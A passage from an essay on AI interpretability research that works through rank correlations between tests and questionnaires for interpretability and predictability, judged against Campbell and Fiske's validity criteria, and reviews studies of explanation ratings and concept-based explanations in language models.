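| Scoring rule | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Decision tree | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Network with named concepts | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Large network | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sealed model that approves nearly everyone | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

To compare two columns, we subtract the ranks in each row, square the differences and add them up. For five systems, the rank correlation is 1 minus this total divided by 20. The correlation is 1 if the columns match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the two interpretability columns, the squared differences are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4, so the correlation is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6.

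| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Interpretability: test and questionnaire | 0.6 |
| Predictability: test and questionnaire | 0.6 |
| Interpretability test and predictability questionnaire | 0.2 |
| Interpretability questionnaire and predictability test | 0.5 |
| Both tests | −0.1 |
| Both questionnaires | 0.9 |

The two measures of each property agree fairly well, and better than measures that differ in both property and method. But the two questionnaires agree best, so these measures fail Campbell and Fiske's test. The officers' answers may mostly reflect how much they like a system. A researcher who used only questionnaires would conclude that interpretability and predictability are almost the same, while one who used only tests would conclude that they are unrelated. Five systems are far too few to rely on these correlations, since random rankings would produce a correlation of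 0.6 or more about one time in six.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) asked people to rate two kinds of explanation for identifying fake reviews, written sentences and highlighted words. Answers to the questions within each scale were correlated, as they should be, but many of the scales were too highly correlated with each other to pass the usual checks that they measure different things. The researchers kept the scales separate, partly because earlier work treats the ideas as distinct, and advised readers to interpret the differences with caution. That earlier work supports a difference in meaning, but it can't show that these ratings measured different things. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) is stricter and treats such high correlations as a sign that the measures are contaminated.

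Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, come closest to the full test. They studied concepts inside small language models, such as one that responds to compass directions. They measured a concept's faithfulness by altering it and recording how much the model's output changed, and its readability by calculating how similar in meaning its associated words were.

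They first discarded four measures that gave inconsistent results. The score based on a language model's description of a neuron, for example, varied too much when they repeated it. The remaining measures of faithfulness had an average correlation of about 0.5 with one another and between 0 and 0.3 with measures of readability, which is the pattern Campbell and Fiske looked for.

Part of the 0.5 comes from shared methods, because faithfulness measures agreed more when they altered the concept or measured the change in the same way. The readability of the words that activate a concept had a correlation of less than 0.15 with the readability of the words it makes the model produce, so "readability" may be two properties. Li and colleagues also studied properties of explanations, and faithfulness and readability are at most parts of interpretability.

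Other experiments compare particular measures without testing whether each one captures its property. For example, tools that read activations didn't improve predictions of how language models would respond to edited prompts. This could mean that understanding a model doesn't always help predict its behavior, or that the tools didn't provide much understanding. We can't tell which without a separate measure of understanding.

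None of these studies measures all four properties on the same systems. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies, most tests of how well people understand models use tiny ones, and recordability has no accepted score. A proper test would need several measures of each property and dozens of systems, including unusual ones such as secret models that behave regularly and simple rules that produce erratic results. If every system in the sample were either simple and steady or complicated and erratic, measures of interpretability and predictability would correlate even if they measured different things.
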